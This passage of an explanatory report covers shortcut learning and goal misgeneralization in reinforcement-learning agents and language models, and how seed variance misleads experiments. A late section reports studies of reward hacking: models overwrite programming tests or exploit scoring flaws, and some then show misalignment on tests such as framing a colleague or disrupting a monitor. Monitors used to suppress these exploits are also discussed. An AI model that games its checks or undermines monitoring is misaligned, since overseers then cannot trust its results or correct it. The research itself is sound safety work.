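Each row comes from one run with one seed. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because even an agent trained without any cue searched up to 1.8 points more often or 2.2 points less often when the researchers added one of the cues to a mathematics problem. The differences of 0 to 2.1 points at the three weaker correlations are therefore not evidence of a shortcut, and the gap between 12.1 and 11.7 is too small to be meaningful. The drop from 11.7 to zero is too large to dismiss as noise.

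Those comparisons don't show how much two agents would differ if only their seeds differed. Most of the comparisons have exactly the same search rate without the cue on DeepMath, 2.4%, so they seem to come from one trained agent. Using two sets of test problems doesn't solve this, because the same six agents answered both.

Of the six runs, the three with the strongest correlations show clear extra searching and the other three do not. If strength made no difference, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 20, so stronger correlations probably cause more needless searching. The location of the threshold is much less certain, because with one run per value, a step can appear by chance.

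Corr. can't be converted exactly to k, partly because the agent loses no reward for a needless search if its answer is still right. This might be one reason the shortcut persisted even when 20% of the cued examples contradicted it. In the corner maze, 10% was enough to eliminate it, but there the mouse usually lost its entire reward if it went to the wrong place.

If the researchers had tested only a Corr. of 100%, they would have found a strong effect and had no sign that it might vanish in a less one-sided training set. Testing only 70% would have given them no reason to suspect this cue.

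### The effect of training length

The point at which a sweep stops training can change the curve. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall usually blocked the corridor, but in a share p of the training episodes the corridor was open and gave a quicker route. They call this route a shortcut in the everyday sense of a shorter path, and a designer would want agents to use it.

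The habit of always going the long way round is the closest thing to a shortcut in this reference's sense. It is the best rule in the fraction 1 − p of episodes where the wall is closed. In the rest, the agent still reaches the target, but later. If k is the fraction of episodes in which the habit earns the reward, k is close to 1 for every p, and p changes only how often the agent could have been faster.

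Liu and Borisyuk tested each agent from 50 fixed starting positions, with the wall open and again with it closed, at 36 points during training. All the agents quickly learned the best route when the wall was closed. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 used the opening in about 50% of the tests with the wall open, while agents with p of 0.3 or more used it nearly every time. Testing only p = 0.3 would not have shown that agents can have trouble learning to use the opening, and testing only p = 0.1 might have suggested that such agents cannot learn to use it reliably.

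The agents with a higher p also learned to use the opening sooner. Each agent trained for 6 million more steps after it first began to succeed, and the researchers think all the agents might have learned the best policy with longer training. Some of the difference between p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 may therefore be a difference in learning speed that would eventually disappear.

Even a weak shortcut can control an agent's behaviour temporarily. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a grid world where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes (k ≈ 0.33) and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went directly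 to the cheese only in the last stage. A test would have found strong reliance on location in the middle stage but little or none in the last.

Elliott and colleagues explain such stages with a theory of an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner assigns each group of similar policies a cost of

nG + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes it has observed, G is the average regret of the policies, and λ measures their complexity. It favours the group with the lowest cost. When n is small, a simple policy with high regret can win. As n grows, the regret term grows faster than the complexity term, and the learner switches to a more complex policy with lower regret.

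An invented example shows how this could produce a threshold in k. Suppose the goal rule's λ is 10 higher than the corner rule's, and its regret is lower by 1 − k, the approximate reward gap in the grid world. The learner switches to the goal rule when n(1 − k) exceeds 10 log n. With natural logarithms, this takes about 650 episodes at k = 0.90, about 9,100 at k = 0.99 and about 117,000 at k = 0.999. If training stops after 10,000 episodes, the learner follows the goal rule at the first two strengths and the corner rule at the third. A sweep would show a threshold between 0.99 and 0.999, and longer training would move it closer to 1.

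Real training differs from this idealised learner, so the numbers are only illustrative. In the experiment by Elliott and colleagues, regret fell sharply at stage changes while the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts. The effect of longer training in the dish maze also fits the general pattern, though less well at the smallest shares of disambiguating levels.

The language-model runs of Yang and colleagues were very short by comparison, with 30 training steps of 64 questions each. That is 1,920 questions, less than two passes through the training set. More training could move their threshold too, in a direction that is hard to predict. The agent would see the contradicting examples more often, but it would also get better at using web search, and the reward would still not penalise needless searches.

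### Gradual, threshold and flat curves

The table covers the sweeps that used ordinary training, without a search for high-regret levels.

| Sweep | What varied | Approximate k | Seeds per value | Where behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Random coin in 0%, 2% or more of levels | 1, 0.98 or less | Several, number not given | Largely between 0% and 2% |
| Langosco and colleagues, maze | Size of the goal region, 1 to 16 | Depends on the rule | Several, number not given | Only when the region was large |
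| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, corner maze | Disambiguating levels, 0.001% to 10% | 0.99999 to 0.90 | 8 | Around 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, tool use | Corr., 50% to 100% | No exact equivalent | 1 | Between 70% and 80% |
| Liu and Borisyuk, open wall | p, from 0.1 upwards | Close to 1 throughout | Several | Between 0.1 and 0.3 |

The general decline in reliance is well supported, since it appears in different tasks with different kinds of agent. Its exact shape is harder to establish, partly because it depends on the scale of the graph. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the share of disambiguating levels on a logarithmic scale, so 0.1% to 1% takes up as much of the axis as 1% to 10%. On a linear scale of k from 0 to 1, every share from 0.001% to 1% would fit into the last hundredth of the axis. A change that looks gradual on the logarithmic scale could therefore look abrupt on the linear one.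 A claim about a threshold is clearer if it gives the range of k within which the change occurs.

Averaging over seeds can also hide differences between agents. An average score of half the maximum in the corner maze could mean that every agent finds the cheese half the time, or that half the agents always find it and the rest never do. Maps of where individual agents find the cheese give some evidence of gradual change within agents. As disambiguating levels became more common, the area in which an agent found the cheese generally grew, though some agents failed to find it in isolated spots. But each map shows only the first of the eight seeds, so large differences between agents remain possible.

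The corner maze threshold has the best support of those claimed, because the experiment used eight seeds and measured skill and goal separately, but it was found for only one cue and one length of training. The step in the tool-use experiment looks sharper but has only one run on each side. The CoinRun curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The steep part could be a threshold or a smooth decline, because there are no data between 0% and 2%.

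ACCEL with exact regret is the best example of a flat curve. It avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes as the share of disambiguating levels varied by a factor of 10,000. Calculating exact regret required a program to compute the best possible return in every level, which is easy in a small maze but usually impossible in a realistic task.

A curve can also be flat because the agents have learned nothing useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a variant that selected the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In the corner maze, for most training mixes, about 80% of the levels it stored had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly on both disambiguating and ordinary levels, whatever the share of disambiguating levels in the mix. On a graph that showed only how often they reached the cheese in disambiguating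 levels, they would look like agents that followed the shortcut at every k.

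## Why identical training gives different agents

Two agents trained with the same program, k and number of episodes can still pursue different goals because their seeds differ. The difference starts with small random choices, and reinforcement learning can enlarge it because an agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from next.

### What a seed controls

A seed can control the initial weights, the training levels, the sampled actions and the order in which the algorithm uses recorded experience. Most algorithms shuffle recent experience and split it into small batches before each update.

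Some programs use one random number generator for all of this, so changing k can alter more than the position of the goal. If the program draws an extra random number whenever it places the goal outside the corner, every later draw shifts. Two runs with the same seed but different k then soon get different walls and starting squares.

Separate generators for weights, levels and actions avoid this problem. They also let a researcher find out which source of randomness matters. For example, a researcher could train ten agents with the same initial weights on different levels, and ten more with different initial weights on the same levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed weights and levels together, so we can't tell their effects apart. For language models, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which initial weights and data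 order contributed equally to differences in performance.

Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same agent. Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions can change the total. In a standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. If several copies of the environment run at once and return episodes as they finish, the episodes can also arrive in a different order. A new chip or software version can also change the rounding.

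Researchers can often force the hardware to run operations in a fixed order, though this usually makes training slower. A fixed order helps them repeat a particular run and find errors in the program, but it doesn't show whether another seed would give a similar agent.

### How small differences grow

An agent collects its own training examples by acting, whereas a classifier usually learns from a fixed set. Suppose two agents begin training in the grid world at k = 0.99, and both wander at first.

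The first agent happens to drift up and to the right in several early episodes and reaches a goal in the corner. Training makes those moves more likely, so the agent goes to the upper right more often in the next episodes. Nearly all goals are there, so it earns more rewards, which make the same moves more likely still. When the goal is elsewhere, the agent seldom reaches it, so it rarely earns a reward for going anywhere else.

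The second agent's initial weights happen to make it respond more strongly to seeing the goal. Its early successes also end in the corner, but the updates strengthen "move towards the goal" more than "move up and right". When the goal is elsewhere, this agent often reaches it and earns a reward that the first agent misses. The two agents are now learning from different data, although the level generator uses the same k for both.

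Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, published a toy model in 2026 that reduces this feedback to a short equation. The policy keeps a score for each available action. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. One training step changes the score of action i by

η × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the probability of the action, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the action's advantage. The probability matters because the agent learns from an action only when it tries it. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the one that the agent already tries more often gets a larger update.

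Geodesic also applies the equation to internal patterns that each produce a whole way of behaving. To do something similar in the grid world, suppose the agent chooses one of three rules at the start of each episode: head for the corner (probability 0.30), head for the goal (0.20), or wander (0.50). At k = 1, the first two rules earn 1. Assume that wandering earns nothing. The average reward is then 0.50, so with a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.15 to the corner rule's score and 0.10 to the goal rule's score, and subtracts 0.25 from the wandering rule's score.

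The table shows how these invented starting values change during training, assuming that each step is very small and uses exact averages. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Training time | Corner rule | Goal rule | Wandering | Corner ÷ goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |
| About 6 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 2 |
| About 20 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 3 |
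| About 110 | 85% | 14% | 0.6% | 6 |

The goal rule becomes more likely at first because it earns more reward than wandering. It then loses probability to the corner rule, although both always earn the same reward. The change slows as wandering disappears, because the advantages of both successful rules approach zero. Geodesic proves the general result for very small steps: if two actions share the highest reward and some other action earns less, the ratio of the larger of the two actions' probabilities to the smaller always increases.

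If each update used exact averages, two agents that started with the same action probabilities would end up the same. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of episodes, so chance can make one of two equally likely actions more likely than the other. Geodesic simulated this by starting many runs with the two best actions equally likely. The runs ended with very different policies, and they differed more when the batches were small and the learning rate was high.

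A small batch can give one rule a substantial lead by chance in the first few updates, and a high learning rate turns that lead into a larger change in the policy. If the agent follows the corner rule and the goal rule with probability 0.25 each, it uses them equally often in only about one in five batches of 8 episodes. The difference between their shares of the batch has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in a batch of 512 episodes.

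The toy model has only one task and three actions, and its exact behaviour depends on the softmax form. Geodesic offers it as an aid to intuition and says it doesn't prove that language models behave this way. A neural network also shares its weights across many situations, so an update in one maze changes behaviour in others.

### Why chance has more room near k = 1

If the corner rule again earns k on average and the goal rule earns 1, the same equation shows how k limits the influence of an early lead. With the starting probabilities in the table, the corner rule's score grows faster than the goal rule's at the first step if k is above about 0.81. At k = 0.99, the first update is 0.148 for the corner rule and 0.101 for the goal rule. At k = 0.50, the updates are 0.045 and 0.130, so the goal rule immediately begins to catch up.

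Once the agent has stopped wandering, let s be the probability of the corner rule and g that of the goal rule. Each step then raises the score of the goal rule by

η × s × g × (1 − k)

and lowers the score of the corner rule by the same amount. With s = 0.85, g = 0.15 and a learning rate of 1, this is about 0.013 at k = 0.90 and 0.0013 at k = 0.99. The second figure is less than a hundredth of the first update to the corner rule at that k. At k = 1 the correction is zero.

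In this idealised model, the highest-reward rule always wins eventually, as Geodesic notes. For any k below 1, that is the goal rule. But correcting an early lead for the corner rule may take far longer than the lead took to form, so a run can end while the corner rule still controls the agent. When k is near 1, two seeds that produce different early leads are therefore more likely to produce different final agents.

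Geodesic gives an example of the same conflict between an early lead and a higher reward, in which a language model can either solve a task properly or cheat. The model can properly solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always works, so solving earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If the two are equally likely at the start, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve the tasks properly, then switches to cheating if training continues long enough. When the simulation used sampled attempts instead of exact averages, some runs learned to cheat from starting points where the exact version had not done so after the same amount of training.

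Some training algorithms provide even less information for correcting an early lead. Group-based methods, often used for language models, have the agent attempt the same task several times and compare each reward with the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the group produces no update. In an ordinary grid world level, the corner rule and the goal rule both succeed, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt follows one of these rules.

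A group of eight attempts at a disambiguating level is informative only if some attempts follow the corner rule and others follow the goal rule. If the agent follows the corner rule 85% of the time, about 73% of groups contain both. If it follows the corner rule 99% of the time, only about 8% do. At k = 0.99, about 100 of every 10,000 groups are on disambiguating levels, so an agent that follows the corner rule 99% of the time would get only about 8 updates that favour the goal rule.

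Uninformative groups are common in practice. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak in a conversation, and about 15 of every 16 groups in the original set-up produced no update. They then doubled the group size, made the sampling more random and trained for longer. The uninformative share fell to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at about the same point.

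### Colour or shape in a maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did the largest set of repeated runs on goal misgeneralization. They trained five groups of 100 agents and one of 512, changing only the seed within each group. To reproduce a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, they trained the first group to reach a yellow line in a maze with textured backgrounds, then gave those agents a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

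In training, the right colour and the right shape always appeared together. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, "go to yellow" was a shortcut with k = 1.

The researchers measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. Because an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, they treated 80% as a full preference.

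When agents chose between the yellow gem and a red line, most kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as skilled but had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem, again mostly without losing skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the yellow line appears in both of those channels. An agent can earn the full reward by detecting the line through either one.

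On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can still see the yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. In the green channel, the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on the green channel goes to the line. The two agents may differ mainly in the channel they use, even though one seems to care about colour and the other about shape.

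The earlier textures contained uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which might have favoured one channel. To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, many showed no strong preference, and those with a clear preference split roughly evenly. The agents that preferred red lost some skill, but those that preferred green did not.

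The explanation also predicts that agents that prefer the green line to the red line will prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is invisible in the green channel. The two preferences were correlated, and the first accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, but the researchers had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape as well as colour.

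Another result fits this explanation less well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line was visible in only one channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization, since the agents had no choice of channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, which the researchers can't explain. The choice of channel probably accounts for much of the variation between the agents trained on yellow lines, but something else also varies with the seed.

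The 512 agents learned to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. The researchers tested each agent on 11 choices between pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each choice. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another strongly preferred purple lines and did worse than a random agent when both lines appeared in only one channel. A third had no colour preference and performed well in every test.

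Among the results of 512 agents, some will look odd by chance, and the researchers dismiss one of theirs as almost certainly a statistical artefact. The strongest cases are more convincing, because with 1,000 test levels, random error in a measured preference has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to make indifference look like a strong preference. The experiment shows that a training procedure with a typical result can occasionally produce a very different agent, though not how often this happens in other tasks.

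### Separate clusters of results

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits without reinforcement learning, in language models that learned from fixed text rather than from data they generated themselves. Seed differences can therefore arise without feedback between behaviour and data, although that feedback can enlarge them.

One task was to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules. The correct rule uses the structure of the sentence to find the main auxiliary verb, while a simpler rule relies on word order. The test used sentences on which the rules disagree, so a model scored 100% if it always followed the correct rule and 0% if it always followed the simpler one.

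The researchers trained 80 models on each mixture of data. The question examples always fitted both rules, but the researchers varied the share of other sentences whose structure encouraged the correct rule. When that share was 10%, some models scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. Results that form two separate clusters are called bimodal, and their average may not describe any actual model. Even when all the other sentences encouraged the correct rule, some models learned the simpler one.

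This sweep resembles holding k at 1 while changing how easily the model learns each rule. The other sentences changed how likely a model was to learn the correct rule but did not make the question examples less ambiguous.

Larger models applied their rules more consistently, but they did not all apply the same rule. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, most three-layer models clustered around a score of 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

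A split can also come from the measure, for example if a test counts an almost correct answer as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues checked for this with a continuous measure, the probability each model assigned to the correct answers. The two clusters remained, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions, the models' scores formed clusters, but their error on the training text gave little sign of this because it formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical group.

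### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning of a language model usually starts from weights set by earlier training, so the seed has less influence over them than over a maze agent's initial weights. The seed can still affect the order of the questions and which answers the model tries, and published results vary considerably from run to run.

Mendi and Bent measured whether a model's written reasoning influenced its decision to speak. In one test, they cut off the reasoning halfway. In another, they replaced it with neutral text of the same length. Before reinforcement learning, 27.7% of decisions changed in the first test and 40.3% in the second. This positive difference of 12.6 percentage points means that the first half of the reasoning helped to preserve the original decision.

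The model was trained either with a reward for correct decisions or with that reward plus a bonus when completing the reasoning changed the decision. Training was run with three random seeds for each reward.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions with bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the simpler reward, the effect changed sign between seeds, although each of the six results was statistically significant. The three results for that reward span 0.180, while the averages for the two rewards differ by only about 0.056. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, not the individual test question, as the unit for comparing rewards. The experiment shows that a seed can reverse the apparent effect of training on a language model, though it doesn't measure reliance on a shortcut.

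Seeds also affected the side effects of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic had reported that models that learned to reward hack in programming tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with openly available models. Their models consistently learned to reward hack but did not consistently become misaligned.

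In one version of the experiment, the team first trained the models on documents describing the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, learned to exploit the scoring with both seeds. In a test called "Frame Colleague", the smaller model had a misalignment rate of 65% with the first seed and 39% with the second. The larger model's rates were 25% and 15%.

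Which seed gave the worse results depended on the test. On "Monitor Disruption", the second seed gave a higher rate than the first for both the smaller model (10% against 4%) and the larger one (15% against 9%). When the team also described the exploits in the prompt during reinforcement learning, the smaller model's rate on "Frame Colleague" was 44% with the first seed and 71% with the second, the reverse of the earlier order. A seed that gives a higher rate in one set-up may therefore give a lower rate in another.

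Two seeds per model are too few to estimate how much the results usually vary. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues also hand-picked a saved copy of the model to test, from just after reward hacking peaked, and that choice may explain some of the difference between runs. They suggest other reasons for the inconsistent misalignment across their experiments, including model size and exploits that are easy to memorise.

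Results differed more sharply between seeds when researchers tried to prevent reward hacking in a smaller language model, Qwen 3 4B. They used three seeds per method and gave the model programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. When a monitor penalised or removed suspected exploits during training, in most runs the model either stopped reward hacking completely or ended up doing it in 40% to 60% of its answers. Another method changed the training prompt to present the exploit as acceptable. With that method, the model ended some runs with little reward hacking and learned the exploit almost completely in others. The researchers concluded that using several seeds is critical for judging whether such a method works.

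## How differences between seeds lead to wrong conclusions

A researcher sees only a few of the agents that a training set-up could produce, and other seeds might have led to a different conclusion. Differences between seeds can mislead researchers in several ways, and readers can often spot the mistake from the published numbers.

### A false difference between two groups

Two groups of runs rarely have the same average, even if they were trained in exactly the same way. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with one algorithm and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return during training. The two curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

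A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, estimated from the spread within each group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups have the same true average. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. All ten runs came from one set-up, so the true averages were the same and the significant result was a false positive.

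The reported values of t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 need some caution because Henderson and colleagues describe them as averages of the test over the whole of training. With five runs per group, a single test with t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so 0.0016 is probably a separate average of many p-values. Such an average has no clear meaning as a probability, and testing many points on the same curves adds little evidence because they all come from the same ten agents. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper gives the test result for one of them. The example shows that identical training can produce a convincing false difference, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

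In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared "two algorithms" with five seeds each, obtained p = 0.031, and then revealed that both were the same algorithm. To estimate how often such false positives occur, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a significant difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found one slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, found one about 10% of the time. All the groups came from the same 42 runs, so these rates are only estimates for one algorithm and one task.

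The error rate also depends on how the results are distributed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) found that, in simulations with bimodal results and unequal spreads, two rank-based tests gave false positives more than 10% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Shortcut experiments can easily produce such results, because a cell in which half the agents take the shortcut has a much wider spread than one in which nearly all do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about coding agents, whose attempts may divide between complete success and early failure.

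Simple counts also often differ by chance. Suppose two training methods each produce a corner agent half the time, and a researcher trains five agents with each. The number of corner agents will differ by at least two in 34% of such comparisons and by at least three in 11%. Getting three corner agents from one method and one from the other is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

Readers should check how many runs each group has and whether the statistical test uses one number per run. If the researchers also compared two batches of runs from the same method, that comparison shows how large a difference chance can produce.

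### A false threshold

Suppose the chance that a run produces a corner agent falls gradually as the researcher lowers k through six values. The first row of the table gives these invented chances, and the second gives the chance that at least three of five runs produce corner agents.

| k | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run takes the shortcut | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
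| Most of five runs take it | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With one run per value, the most likely single result is three corner agents followed by three goal agents. Its probability is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19.

This looks like a sharp threshold between 0.99 and 0.98, although the underlying chance only falls from 0.60 to 0.40 there. Just under half of such sweeps would show a clean switch from corner agents to goal agents, either at this position or at another.

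The result is better evidence that strength matters than that the change is sharp. The gradual curve gives this exact pattern a probability of 0.19, about 12 times the 1 in 64 it would have if the chance were 0.5 at every k. A sharp threshold that was equally likely beforehand to lie in any of the five gaps between neighbouring values would give it a probability of 0.20. The six runs therefore can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual decline. The one-seed tool-use sweep of Yang and colleagues has the same weakness.

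Running more seeds doesn't help if the researcher reports only the majority result at each value. With five runs per value, the chance that the majority switches only between the third and fourth values rises from 0.19 to about 0.41. Reporting only the majority hides the mixed results that would show the change is gradual. Reporting only the median has the same effect when each agent nearly always follows one rule.

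Zhao and colleagues found real examples by training small language models of increasing size. In one task, the models learned to count on short sequences and then had to count on longer ones. The researchers trained 250 models of each size and compared models with the same seed number across sizes. As size increased, performance jumped suddenly with seed 93 but improved steadily with seed 205. The researchers chose these two seeds as extreme cases. Also, using the same seed number doesn't give models of different sizes related starting weights. A study with one run per size could have found only the sudden jump or only the steady improvement.

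In an addition task with 200 seeds per model size, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of models scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. High scores did first appear abruptly, once models reached a minimum size. That size was well below the one at which most models succeeded, so a curve based on single runs could have put the threshold in the wrong place.

A sharp step in the results may not be real if each value of k has only one run, or if a report gives only medians or majorities. Counts of runs, such as 5 of 5, 4 of 5, 3 of 5 and 1 of 5, would show a gradual change.

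### A missed minority

If a share p of all possible runs would produce a shortcut agent, the chance that n independent runs include none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Shortcut rate | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.20 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

With three seeds, a researcher has a 51% chance of missing a shortcut that one agent in five would learn. With ten seeds, the chance of missing it falls to 11%. Rarer outcomes take far more runs to detect. If the true rate is 1 in 512, like that of the skilled agent that preferred the white gem in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiment, a researcher using ten seeds would miss such an agent 98% of the time.

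Differences between seeds can make a useless countermeasure look effective. Suppose a training method produces shortcut agents 20% of the time, and a researcher adds a countermeasure that does nothing. Five new runs would contain no shortcut agents about one time in three, and the researcher might then report that the countermeasure had eliminated the problem. Comparing these runs with five earlier ones would add little evidence, since the earlier group would probably contain only one or two shortcut agents.

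Missing the minority of agents that learn the shortcut can also create a false threshold. In the six-value example, the chances of learning it at the two lowest strengths are 0.20 and 0.10. With three seeds at each, there is a 37% chance of seeing no corner agents at either. The shortcut would then seem to disappear at a k of about 0.95, although one agent in ten still learns it at 0.90.

The same problem arises at high values of k, where a minority of agents may learn the intended behaviour. If all five agents trained at k = 0.999 go to the corner, that doesn't prove that every agent trained at that value would.

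When a paper uses words such as "never", "always" or "eliminated", readers should check the number of runs. Even if the true shortcut rate were 45%, five runs would produce no shortcut agents about one time in 20.

### The average of two clusters

An average success rate of 40% in the grid world could come from two agents that always go to the goal and three that never do, or from five that each go there in 40% of the tests. In the first case, the researcher should ask why some runs learned a different rule. In the second, the researcher should ask why each agent behaves inconsistently, which may depend on the mazes or starting positions.

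Averages can even make a trend appear to reverse. In the counting task of Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because larger models succeeded less often, while average accuracy among the successful models did not fall. Someone who saw only the overall average might have looked for a reason why size harms counting skill.

A reader can sometimes detect the clusters from the standard deviation. For n runs with scores between 0 and 1 and an average of m, the largest possible sample standard deviation is

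√[n × m × (1 − m) / (n − 1)].

If five runs have an average success rate of 0.40, their standard deviation can be at most 0.55, and it reaches that limit only if every score is 0 or 1. If each agent had a true success rate of 40% and took 100 tests, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.05. Readers can therefore infer from a reported standard deviation near the upper limit that the scores form separate clusters, even if the paper doesn't show individual runs.

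Error bars can be a similar warning sign. If two agents always succeed and three never do, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean success rate, based on the t-distribution, runs from −0.28 to 1.08. A success rate can't be below 0 or above 1, so the bell-shaped distribution assumed in the calculation doesn't fit the results.

### Test episodes mistaken for training runs

Testing an agent takes much less compute than training one, so a study may contain thousands of test episodes but only a few training runs. Suppose one agent goes to the corner in 9,700 of 10,000 disambiguating episodes. A confidence interval computed from these episodes is narrow, about 96.7% to 97.3%. It describes this agent well, but another seed might produce an agent that nearly always goes to the goal.

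*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) defines the experimental unit as the smallest observation that researchers can assign randomly and independently. In a sweep, the researcher assigns a value of k and a seed to each run, so the run is the unit for questions about training. One agent's test episodes share its weights and training history, so they are repeated measurements of that single unit. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) reports that many biomedical studies fail to account for such dependence, and warns that those studies' conclusions are often potentially very misleading.

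To see why more episodes can't replace more runs, consider n runs with m test episodes each. Let B be the standard deviation of the agents' true shortcut rates, and let W be the typical standard deviation of single episodes around an agent's own rate. The variance of the overall average is then

B²/n + W²/(n × m).

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If three of five agents always go to the corner and the other two never do, that term is already zero. Testing each agent 1,000 times gives 5,000 episodes but no more information about training than testing each one once.

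If the researcher nevertheless treats the 5,000 episodes as independent, the confidence interval for the shortcut rate is 60% plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. Treating the five runs as the independent units gives an interval from about 15% to 95%.

The mistake has an even larger effect on comparisons. Suppose two identical methods each produce a corner agent half the time, and every agent is completely consistent. A researcher trains five agents per method and tests each agent 1,000 times. The two groups will contain different numbers of corner agents in 75% of comparisons. All of these differences will come out as significant in a test that treats the episodes as independent, so the test's false positive rate is 75% instead of 5%.

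Variation in a single agent's scores also matters. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm, and recorded 100 games per trained agent. In one combination, agents from different seeds had similar score distributions, and most of the variation was between games played by the same agent. With only a few games per agent, this variation might have looked like an effect of the seeds.

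When Clary and colleagues combined the Space Invaders scores of agents from different seeds, the scores formed two clusters. For one algorithm playing Q\*bert, each individual agent's scores fell into two clusters, and the average score of 2,425 was among the least common results. Training more agents would show how often each kind of agent occurs in Space Invaders, while running more test games would give a better picture of how a Q\*bert agent behaves. The researchers recommend reporting the distribution of scores from several seeds to show both kinds of variation.

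Testing an agent on too few episodes can also put it in the wrong category. An agent with no preference between the goal and the corner has about an 11% chance of going to the same one in at least eight of ten episodes. Running more episodes helps measure each agent accurately, but it doesn't increase the number of agents.

The clearest sign of this mistake is a very large sample size beside a very small number of seeds. Readers can check which number the researchers used to calculate the standard error. Episodes are the right unit for a claim about one specific agent, such as a model that people already use, but not for a claim that a value of k makes agents take the shortcut.

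### Choosing seeds or strengths after seeing the results

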